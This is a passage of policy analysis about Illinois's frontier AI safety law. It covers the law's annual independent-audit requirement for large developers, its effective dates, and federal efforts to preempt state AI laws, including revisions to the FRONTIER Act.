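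Illinois will also require developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. A developer pays for the audit whether or not its models pass, so the expense doesn't change what it should do after a flag. But an audit could make violations easier to detect, and a smaller fine is enough when detection is more likely. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that large developers' duties on audits and safety frameworks begin a year later.

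Congress could still override state laws like this one. The main attempts to override them so far have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, one of its sponsors published a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text of the revised version was still unpublished at the end of November.
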